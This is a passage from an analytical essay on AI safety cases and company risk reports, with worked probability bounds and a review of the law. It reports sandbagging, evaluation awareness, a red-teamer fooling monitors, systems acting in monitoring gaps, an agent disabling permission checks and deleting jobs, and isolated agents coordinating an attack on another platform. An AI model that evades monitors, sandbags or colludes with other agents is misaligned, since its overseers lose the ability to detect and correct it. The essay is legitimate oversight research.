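Anthropic also ran positive controls to check whether its audits could find problems that researchers had planted. An automated audit identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours in versions of an older system. If those ten behaviours are treated as random draws from the ones that matter, the exact 95% confidence interval for the audit's success rate is 35% to 93%. One of the three it missed, a kind of deliberate underperformance in research, is directly relevant to sabotage. In another exercise, a person working with an auditing agent found all three sabotaging models, but Anthropic hadn't trained those models to conceal what they were doing.

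The company calls evaluation awareness the biggest challenge for its assessments. In August it argued that this awareness only partially undermines them. Mowshowitz replies that awareness undermines them much more if the system is dangerous. I think he is right. A harmless system behaves well whether or not it recognises a test, so measuring the effect of awareness on harmless systems reveals little about how a dangerous one would use it.

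### The argument from continuity

Anthropic also relies on experience with earlier systems. It had released Claude Opus 4.5 and others widely, including for fairly high-stakes work. The argument has three steps:

1. Nobody saw warning signs of dangerous coherent goals in the earlier systems.
2. If they had had such goals, someone would probably have seen signs.
3. The new system is similar in training and ability, so it probably doesn't have such goals either.

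The first step is documented. The second is easier to defend for the earlier systems than for the new one, because they were weaker. In April, Anthropic wrote that systems up to Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide such goals across a large volume of use.

The exception, which Anthropic acknowledges, is a system that decides it can't risk getting caught and does nothing noticeable for many months after release. Its record would look the same as a harmless system's. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that a system at this level would do this without earlier failures that revealed the danger, but the record can't confirm that.

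The argument depends mostly on the third step, because there are too few earlier systems for their record alone to show that the risk is low. Suppose 20 earlier systems were all known to be harmless, and the new one were a random draw from the same population. The 95% upper bound on its chance of being dangerous would still be 14%. To conclude that danger is "very unlikely", Anthropic has to argue that the new system resembles the old ones in the ways that determine its goals. Even that may not be enough, since someone could poison the training data without changing the training method or the system's abilities. Anthropic says it can't definitively rule this out.

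Anthropic doesn't present continuity as a general argument for the safety of future systems. When Mythos Preview turned out to be a bigger jump than earlier releases, the company gave the argument less weight, but still counted it as some evidence on the grounds that continuity remained in the aspects of development most relevant to alignment. The public version of that passage has redactions, so most readers can't check how similar those aspects were, though reviewers with the full text may be able to.

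Reducing the weight was the right response, but the April update gives no rule for how large a jump would invalidate the argument. The 2025 pilot report was more specific about when its conclusion applied. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the pilot report extended its conclusion only to future systems within a specified scope.

### What a deployment record can bound

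The second step of the continuity argument also depends on how thorough the monitoring was. Suppose a company logs a million sessions, has a monitor read a random 2,000 of them, and gets no alarms. The random sampling guarantees a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on the share of logged sessions that would raise an alarm. But a monitor can miss harmful sessions, just as a grader can miss harmful answers. If it recognises only half of them, the upper bound on the share of harmful sessions doubles to 0.3%.

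The company would have to measure that recognition rate on planted examples and assume that real sabotage looks similar. The bound also doesn't cover sessions outside the log, tasks the company hasn't yet given the system, or the next system. A perfect record of writing code under supervision is weak evidence of how a more capable successor will behave when it runs a research project alone.

In February, an AI monitor read at least 10% of the prompts from most internal users of Anthropic's coding tool. The company had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside customers, and relied on users and researchers to report problems. The continuity argument still draws on wide outside use. Customers would probably notice and report a system that openly wrecked their work, but they might never notice one that subtly biased their research.

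Anthropic gave more detail about internal monitoring in August. The sampling rates below come from a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The last column shows how many separate harmful actions would give the monitor a 95% chance of reading at least one, assuming random sampling.

| Internal traffic | Share the monitor reads | Harmful actions needed |
|---|---|---|
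| Outputs with written reasoning, from common agent software | All | 1 |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 14,978 |

A monitor can read a harmful action without recognising it as harmful. A second stage filters out false alarms before anything reaches a person. Mowshowitz reports that this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. Researchers then review about 50 records of agent activity a week.

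Anthropic argues that a system would need repeated attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of these attempts would be monitored, and that people would catch at least one and respond in time. The figures in the table support this argument only if harmful actions occur independently of what is monitored. Anthropic says that a sufficiently aware system could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring. If the system acted only in those gaps, making more attempts would not increase its chance of being caught.

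Some AI use isn't recorded. The August report describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored automatically, and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

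### Eleven months without a filter

A record can also be empty because no monitoring was in place. The February report covers chemical and biological weapons as well as sabotage. It rates the risk that someone would use Anthropic's systems to make a known type of weapon "very low but not negligible", and lists classifiers that block dangerous requests among the safeguards.

From May 2025 until April 2026, those biological classifiers did not run on traffic from the contractors who supply human feedback for training. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the contracting firms, had roughly 133 million exchanges without them. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their alarms, so the log would have shown no alarms from these exchanges even if someone had been trying to make a weapon.

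Anthropic later had an AI classifier search the transcripts the company had kept. Excluding those from the company's own red-teaming, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse among them. The company also argues that serious help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. This is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, though its strength depends on how much the classifier misses and which transcripts were kept.

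In August, Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from February's "very low" to "low". The February argument depended on the assumption that the safeguards it described were running wherever they were needed. One planted request through a contractor's account could have shown that this assumption was false.

Anthropic made a smaller correction three days after publishing the April update, clarifying that its red-teaming of training monitoring had covered one key component and not the full system. Results for that component bear on the full system only if the other parts don't lose what it catches.

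### One assumption beneath several others

The August report sets out its argument about sabotage more formally than the earlier ones, in eight claims. It divides the risk from natural misalignment, which nobody put there on purpose, into three types. One is already known. The other two are unknown, and differ in whether the problem is pervasive or appears only in particular contexts. For each type,

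risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent.

Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so all the uncertainty is in the numbers that go into it.

The first of the eight claims is that Anthropic's systems are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight. Anthropic says that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the company puts the chance of pervasive misalignment at 10% before seeing any evidence. If its tests would reveal it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.55%. If safeguards then fail to prevent 20% of the harm, multiplying the first and last factors (0.55% and 20%) gives 0.11%.

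Suppose the system is good at hiding. The tests would then reveal the problem only 10% of the time, so finding nothing lowers the chance of a problem to just 9.1%. The safeguards rely on the same kind of detection, so perhaps they let 90% of the harm through. The product is 8.2%, which is 74 times the earlier figure. Someone who treated the tests and the safeguards as independent would miss most of that increase, because a single false assumption weakens both.

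An experiment at Anthropic supports the same point. METR (2026) had a researcher spend weeks there playing a misbehaving AI system, and with modest effort the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors. But according to METR's June 2026 progress report, the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that current AI systems would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

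That conclusion holds only while AI systems have to do such planning in writing. Anthropic's evidence for this in February included a test in which Opus 4.6 did just as well on mathematics problems when a paraphrase replaced its written reasoning. This suggests that the system doesn't hide a code in its exact wording, at least in mathematics. The result puts no upper bound on what a later system could work out without writing. As OpenAI's Astra showed, that ability can grow sharply from one release to the next, so a company can't assume that later systems will still need to plan in writing.

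### What outside reviewers accepted

METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, including the parts left out of the public version, and agreed with the report's assessment of the risk. In 2026 it reviewed two versions of the sabotage argument for Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR considers the evidence generally clear but thinks more analysis would improve the report in places.

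METR was more critical of the February report's section on AI systems that speed up research. Anthropic argued there that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it does not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". The conclusion may still be true, but without adequate published reasons, a reader has to rely on the company's judgement. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

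Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability. The company's decision that the system hadn't reached its threshold rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. If the 16 were a random sample of staff, the 95% upper bound on the share who thought otherwise would be 17%, but that doesn't limit what the system could do. The same employees' estimates of how much it had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

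Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in the update log for its safety policy that ruling out this threshold had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". The August report adds a measurement of how often Anthropic's systems could find the root cause of problems that its researchers had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a system able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The comparison still depends on the assumption that solving old problems represents research work, but if a later system scored above 85%, the company would have to reconsider either its conclusion or the test.

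Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, has had the authority to request external review of risk reports. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust didn't request one for the August report.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

Other companies publish some of the same kinds of evidence, but don't always combine it into an argument. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* credits Meta's report on its Muse Spark system with reaching an overall assessment of the risk of losing control. Redwood Research considers Meta's report notably better in this respect than OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, although the card contained much relevant evidence, for example about monitoring. Without an overall argument, readers have to guess which results the company is relying on and which assumptions connect them to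 its decision.

Redwood Research is mainly concerned that harmful goals could spread after release. One copy of an AI system might pick up such a goal from unusual material and pass it to other copies through shared files or messages. Testing each copy separately wouldn't reveal this. Meta's report doesn't mention the possibility.

In February, Anthropic argued that copies of Opus 4.6 could communicate only in plain text, through channels that people or software monitored. It concluded that someone would probably notice in time if a large amount of harmful information reached hundreds of copies over a few days. Redwood Research largely agreed with the similar analysis in the April update, but found that the update's later sections, including the overall assessment of risk, never referred to it.

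Such a condition failed in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a large number of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Hundreds then joined an attack on another company's platform.

Isolation matters to a safety argument because it limits how far one agent's discovery can spread. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way around a safeguard. If the agents are isolated, about one will find it on average, and only that agent can use it. If they share a message board, there's a 70% chance that at least one finds it, and then all 1,200 can use it. Tests of single agents would give the same results in both cases.

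The assumption of isolation was conditional, and someone could have checked it by looking for traffic between the agents. Anthropic had a similar failure. After the events at OpenAI, it reviewed its past evaluations and found 141,006 runs in which an AI system had unintended access to the open internet, including three incidents in which a system hacked real websites. A monitor that read a random 0.2% of those runs would have had a 0.6% chance of reading at least one of the three incidents.

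UK AISI also reported tests in which it deliberately gave AI systems internet access, with the normal safeguards removed. In ten of the 122 runs of one challenge, a system took action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its August report, so it couldn't say whether they fitted its claim that known misbehaviour does little harm.

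Anthropic raised its rating for sabotage risk to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The higher rating allows for the chance that the arguments are wrong in a way the company hasn't identified. Mowshowitz points out that the eight claims required the higher rating anyway, because one of them is that the risk from misalignment someone creates on purpose is "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts.

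## How to label and bound each kind of claim

Anthropic raised its rating for sabotage risk partly to allow for mistakes in its own argument, but it didn't say how large that allowance was. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to calculate one. They were interested in claims that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, such as the claim that a particle accelerator poses no threat to humanity. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, they point out, that is the probability of catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is

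P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a company claims a risk of one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1% risk of harm if it does, then

P(harm) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the company did more work and lowered its claim to one in a billion, the total would fall by only about 1%.

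A doubtful argument could also overstate the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but when the claimed risk is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower, so doubt nearly always raises the estimate.

A 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many papers with serious mistakes are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, largely because of rounding and copying errors. AI companies make mistakes too. Anthropic's February argument about biological weapons depended on classifiers that weren't running on contractors' traffic.

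*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The accidents came from inadequate requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where engineers hadn't dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. If AI is similar, a safety argument should allow more for the chance of a missing hazard than for the chance of an arithmetic mistake.

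### Bounds that need no view of the flawed case

Few people can say how dangerous an AI system would be if the argument for its safety were wrong. But a probability can't exceed 1, so the formula still gives an upper bound:

P(harm) ≤ claimed risk + P(unsound).

In the example this is 1.0001%, about a hundred times higher than the previous estimate, but it holds however bad the flawed case turns out to be.

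Most arguments need several assumptions. Let q₁ to qₖ be the chances that each of them fails. The chance that at least one fails is never more than the sum of these, because adding them counts any case with two failures twice. So

P(harm) ≤ claimed risk + q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ.

Adding the failure chances of an argument's parts gives an upper bound on the chance that at least one part fails, even if the failures aren't independent. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, the mathematical description that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations. Suppose these have failure chances of 0.1%, 5% and 1%, which add up to 6.1%. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 6.04%, and if they tended to happen together, it could be as low as 5%. The sum therefore overstates the chance by at most 1.1 percentage points.

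Independence does matter when a company has two separate arguments and needs only one of them to be sound, as it did for RobotCorp's layers of protection. Suppose one argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the other 2%. The chance that both are flawed is 0.02% if the flaws are independent, but otherwise the company can say only that this chance is at most 1%. The company still has to add the risks claimed in both arguments to either figure. Ord and colleagues recommend a second, independent argument for this reason.

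### Dropping an assumption or bending it

For some assumptions, nobody can defend any particular failure probability. The analyst can instead drop the assumption and report the range of answers that the data still allow. This approach is called partial identification and is associated with the economist Charles Manski.

Suppose testers run 1,000 random prompts once each, and 50 runs crash. Of the 950 that finish, 19 give harmful answers. If the testers ignore the crashes, they will report a harm rate of 2%. If they assume nothing about the crashed runs, any number of the 50 could have produced harm, so the rate for this sample lies between 1.9% and 6.9%. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error, but with the same crash rate the range would still be five percentage points wide.

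*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) draws on Manski for a test of whether such a range is good enough. The range passes if the proposed action is justified at every point in it. If the company's limit is 10%, it can go ahead without knowing what the crashed runs would have done. If the limit is 5%, the decision depends on those runs, and the testers should find out why they crashed.

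Sensitivity analysis is less drastic. The analyst gradually relaxes the assumption and finds the point at which the conclusion changes. Suppose a company has the usual 520 clean random tests, which give an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, and will accept a rate of up to 2%. If no kind of prompt is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the bound in use is c × 0.57%, which reaches 2% when c is about 3.5. Readers then only have to decide whether c could be above 3.5, rather than agree on its most likely value.

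This also works for an assumption that is either true or false, because the analyst can vary the chance that it is false. With a claimed risk of one in a million and a limit of one in 1,000, the strict bound stays within the limit if the chance of a flaw is below about 0.1%.

### What each label has to report

A company can combine these bounds with the four labels in five steps, which draw on several sources. The distinction between a random draw and an assumed structure comes from survey statisticians, the details to report about a count come from Kaur's template, and the duty to say what happens if an assumption fails comes from Lin and Liu's disclosure norm. The question of whether the published evidence is enough to support the conclusion comes from METR's reviews of company reports.

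1. Split the argument into claims that each have one kind of support. "The tests were clean, so the system is safe" contains at least three.
2. For each claim, ask what could make it false with all the evidence unchanged. Write down every answer as an assumption.
3. Choose a label and report what the table below requires.
4. For each assumption, give a failure probability, the range without it, or the point at which the conclusion changes.
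5. Give the conclusion the weakest label among the steps it needs, and name the events that would reopen it, such as a new version of the AI system.

| Label | What to report | Who could check it | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established outright | Complete records and grading rules, or the proof and its specification | Anyone with the records or a proof checker | "Graders found no harmful answer in these 520 outputs" |
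| Guaranteed by design | The population, the method of drawing, all runs including discarded ones, and the confidence level | An auditor who can see the random draw and the run logs | "At 95% confidence, the harm rate on the March log is below 0.57%" |
| Conditional and checkable | The assumption, the check, its result, and how large an error it would miss | Someone with the relevant data, preferably outside the company | "If April's users send the same mix of prompts, then…" |
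| Conditional and uncheckable | The assumption, the reasons for believing it, and what evidence would make it checkable | Outside experts can challenge the reasons but can't settle the question | "We assume, and cannot test, that…" |

Writers should use words such as "shows" and "rules out" only for claims with the first two labels. Step 5 is the one companies are likely to resist. If a conclusion needs nine established facts and one uncheckable assumption, its label is "conditional and uncheckable".

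### One argument from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent that buys office supplies for customers. As in the earlier example of a spending cap, the payment software allows one purchase per session and refuses anything above $1,000. Harm here means a purchase that the customer didn't want. The figures are invented, and the company's draft argument is short:

"We tested 3,000 sessions and found no unwanted purchases. The agent therefore makes an unwanted purchase in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions, and losses will average less than $1 per session."

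The dollar figure is the 95% upper bound of 0.1% multiplied by the cap. The procedure turns the draft into seven steps.

| Step | Label | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged no purchase in 3,000 test sessions | Established outright | None, if the records are accurate |
| They would flag fewer than 0.23% of the sessions in last month's log | Guaranteed by design | 0.1% |
| They catch at least 90% of unwanted purchases | Conditional and checkable | 1% |
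| No kind of session will be more than twice as common next month | Conditional and checkable | 2% |
| The agent treats real customers as it treated the test sessions | Conditional and uncheckable | 5% |
| The argument has no other serious flaw | Conditional and uncheckable | 1% |
| No purchase can cost more than $1,000 | Proved for the payment software; conditional and checkable for the agent | Not in the sum |

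The second step uses 99.9% confidence instead of 95% because an unlucky draw is one way the argument can fail, and at 95% it would add five percentage points to the total. The stricter bound is only 0.13 points higher than the 95% bound.

If every step holds, the reviewers would flag at most 0.23% of sessions. They might miss a tenth of the unwanted purchases, which raises the bound to 0.26%, and a change in the mix of sessions could double that to 0.51%. Adding the steps' combined 9.1% chance of failure brings the total to 9.6%, or $96 per session, almost a hundred times the figure in the draft.

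This total applies before the testers draw their sample. It bounds the chance that the agent passes the test and then makes an unwanted purchase in a given session. The true loss is probably far lower than $96, because the bound assumes that if any part of the argument fails, every purchase will be unwanted.

The company might think that even an agent that behaves differently with real customers would make unwanted purchases in at most 10% of sessions. The row for this case would then add 0.5 points instead of 5, and the bound would fall to about $51. But the 10% is another uncheckable assumption, so it needs its own row.

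The last step stays out of the sum because its failure has no maximum cost. If the agent found another way to pay, none of the figures in the table would limit the loss. The conclusion is therefore conditional: "If every purchase goes through the payment software, and our estimates of the failure chances are not too low, losses will average at most $96 per session. Most of this figure comes from doubts that testing has not resolved."

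Testing ten times as many sessions would lower the $96 bound only to about $92. The larger sample is more useful if the company uses it to assume less. With 30,000 clean sessions, the company could allow for a fivefold change in the mix and assume only that reviewers catch half of unwanted purchases. These weaker assumptions are less likely to be wrong. If their chances of being wrong are 0.3% and 0.1%, respectively, the bound falls to about $67, of which $50 comes from the one assumption about how the agent treats real customers.

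If the company drops that assumption, the average loss could be anywhere from $0 to $1,000 per session, which doesn't help it decide whether to release the agent. It can instead fund a trial from a prepaid account that holds $20,000 and can't be overdrawn. The direct loss from purchases is then between $0 and $20,000, however the agent behaves. If the company can afford to refund $20,000, the trial passes the test that Mukundan and colleagues propose. The company still has to make sure the agent can't reach any other money, and the $20,000 limit doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as leaking customers' addresses.

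### Other proposals for stating assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, except where publication would be dangerous, and to have outside experts review the justifications. They say development should stop if the evaluations reveal an unacceptable danger, if the developer fails to list its assumptions, or if the reviewers find the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, they would require the assumptions to hold with very high probability.

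This rule would be hard to satisfy. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how to justify the assumption that testers have found the full extent of what a system could do on its own. A regulator who applied the rule strictly might have to stop work on any system where that assumption matters. Barnett and Thiergart would still want companies to run evaluations whose assumptions are unjustified, because the results are informative, but not to use those results to argue that a system is safe.

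The labels help a regulator decide what to ask for next, but not when to stop a company. A developer that hasn't justified an assumption about next month's traffic can collect a month of data, whereas more data of the same kind won't show whether a system is hiding an ability.

Safety engineers have also worked on how to record objections, which they call defeaters. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and identified 16 things that a defeater's record should contain. They arranged these in a one-page form with fields for what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the engineers are responding. The form also has fields for underlying assumptions, the limits of the response, and the risk that remains.

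One of their examples concerns a drone that flies out of its operator's sight. The safety case assumed that the drone would detect other aircraft more reliably by combining several sensors. According to the card, combining miscalibrated sensors amplifies the errors they share. The problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed fix isn't available on every type of drone, and some risk of missing an aircraft remains.

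A card like this would suit any conditional claim in an AI safety case. Its assumptions field also covers the objection's premises, which is useful because a critic's claim can be as model-dependent as the company's. But the form doesn't combine the remaining risks from different cards, so a company would still need to add them up to see what they mean for its conclusion.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates and classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that go into them. Its types of evidence include formal methods, expert judgement and operational data. These types describe where the evidence came from, not what it assumes. A formal proof, for example, can support either an unconditional claim or a conditional one. Lee and colleagues also point out that many companies build on AI systems that other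 companies maintain and may update without notice. For those companies, "the system is still the version we tested" is an assumption that needs its own label.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for the most advanced AI systems take their name from older industries but not enough of the method. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack is followed directly by evidence, without the argument in which an assumption about elicitation would normally appear. The paper also objects that these safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished system, whereas an aircraft engineer's safety case would cover decisions from the start of design until the aircraft is retired. The five steps have the same weakness if a company carries them out only once, just before release.

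Mukundan and colleagues describe consequences short of a complete stop, which most of these proposals lack. They write about AI systems that make claims about people, such as job applicants. When the evidence doesn't support a claim, the institution using the system might have to narrow the permitted use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions it has already made. An AI company could do much the same, for example by limiting a release to the languages it has tested.

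### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring companies to state their assumptions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and developers of the most capable AI systems can use it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign it must give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each such system.

Two of the code's measures explicitly require signatories to explain their assumptions about how people will use the system and build it into products, and the assumptions behind their forecasts of when they will reach a higher level of risk. Another measure, which may matter more, in effect requires a list of defeaters. Signatories must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk "would no longer hold", and update the report if one of those conditions occurs.

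Companies must also include a safety margin that accounts for poor elicitation and safeguards that someone might circumvent or turn off. But the code lets them express the risk in words such as "moderate". Without numbers, it is hard to tell whether the margin is larger than the uncertainty it is supposed to cover.

The code gives legal weight to a version of Anthropic's continuity argument. A company can treat a new system as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which removes some of its duties, only if the new system's benchmark scores are no higher than the earlier one's, within a negligible margin, and the company knows of no difference that would foreseeably raise the risk. The scores can be checked, but the absence of known differences is weaker evidence because it depends on how hard the company looked. The company must justify the comparison to the AI Office, but it must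 publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

State laws in the US require less on this point. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, but it doesn't mention assumptions. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company might have to rely on that exception if it wrote that its system "cannot" do something when testers had only failed to make it do so.

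New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle a list of safety matters. New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so New York's reports probably don't have to list assumptions either. The act doesn't cover companies that only use or build on other developers' systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The company with the purchasing agent would be exempt if it had bought the underlying system from someone else.

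ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that large AI companies in Illinois will need yearly independent audits and plans for reducing risk. Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) explains that the audits cover developers' safety practices. With enough access, an auditor could confirm that a random draw was really random and that a safeguard was running on all the traffic it was meant to cover, but could confirm neither from the finished report alone.

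### Guessed numbers and ticked boxes

The 5% in the purchasing example is a guess, and nobody could prove that 2% or 15% would be wrong. Adding it to a bound from random sampling can make the guess look like a measurement. Companies should print the two parts separately, 0.5% if everything holds and 9.1% for the chance that something doesn't, so that readers can substitute their own figures. A company that reports only the 0.5% is still guessing, because it treats the second number as zero.

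Safety engineers already use probabilities of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, treat confidence in a safety argument as a subjective probability, so being 95% confident means seeing a 5% chance that the system contains faults. This confidence supports longer predictions from the same test results. If a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is about 50%. With strong prior confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby say, the same record makes another 10,000 hours without failure likely. But that confidence comes from a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for AI, so an AI company can't simply assume that its test results support the same tenfold extrapolation.

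Companies could improve their guesses by recording the assumptions in past reports and which ones turned out to be false. If 3 out of 60 had failed, that would give some support to a 5% chance of failure for a new assumption. But even if the new assumption were a random draw from the same population, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 14%. The record would be least useful for assumptions that can't be checked, because they can fail without anyone noticing.

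Companies may fill in the labels without thinking. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which engineers record many minor objections and leave out the serious ones, so that the safety case looks as if it has survived scrutiny. Neither their form nor a column of labels would prevent this. Honest people may also disagree about which label fits, as Lin and Liu's coders often did about disclosure.

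An auditor can measure part of this problem by drawing claims at random from a company's reports and labelling them again without seeing the original labels. If the auditor agrees with the original labels on all 60 claims sampled, the 95% upper bound on the share of claims that this auditor would label differently is 4.9%. Those few could still include the most important claim, so the auditor should also check every claim whose failure would change the conclusion. These checks would not reveal an assumption that the company left out, so it also helps to pay outsiders to find missing assumptions, as companies already pay red teams to find jailbreaks.

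### When the bound forbids release

For catastrophic harm, the strict bound will almost always be above the acceptable limit. RobotCorp's limit was 1 in 10,000. To get the sum below that, the company would have to be more than 99.99% sure that all its assumptions held, and nobody has evidence that strong about sandbagging. A rule that allowed release only when the strict bound was below the limit would therefore block most advanced systems, including harmless ones.

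The company can go back to the full formula and argue that a failed assumption would rarely lead to catastrophe. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, the risk given a flaw has to be below 1% to meet RobotCorp's limit. The risk may well be that low, since a system could sandbag on a test and still never hurt anyone. But this claim is about a situation in which the company has misunderstood its own system, and it usually can't be checked.

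An AI company could also start by releasing a system to a few users with strict limits on what it can do, then relax the limits as its record grows. Bloomfield and Rushby describe similar reasoning for aircraft. Confirming the required failure rate of about one in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years of testing a single aircraft. But only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so engineers might need confidence for just 100,000 hours. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing can provide that, and each year's record then supports the next.

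This works for harms that are limited in size and would be noticed. A small release reduces the opportunities for a catastrophe but not its severity, and a patient system could still avoid incidents during that release.

If the bound is still above the limit, Barnett and Thiergart's rule would stop development. A government might reasonably decide otherwise, because delay can also do harm, for example if the system would speed up medical research. It would then be accepting a risk based on assumptions that nobody can test, and it could ask the company to name them before the release.
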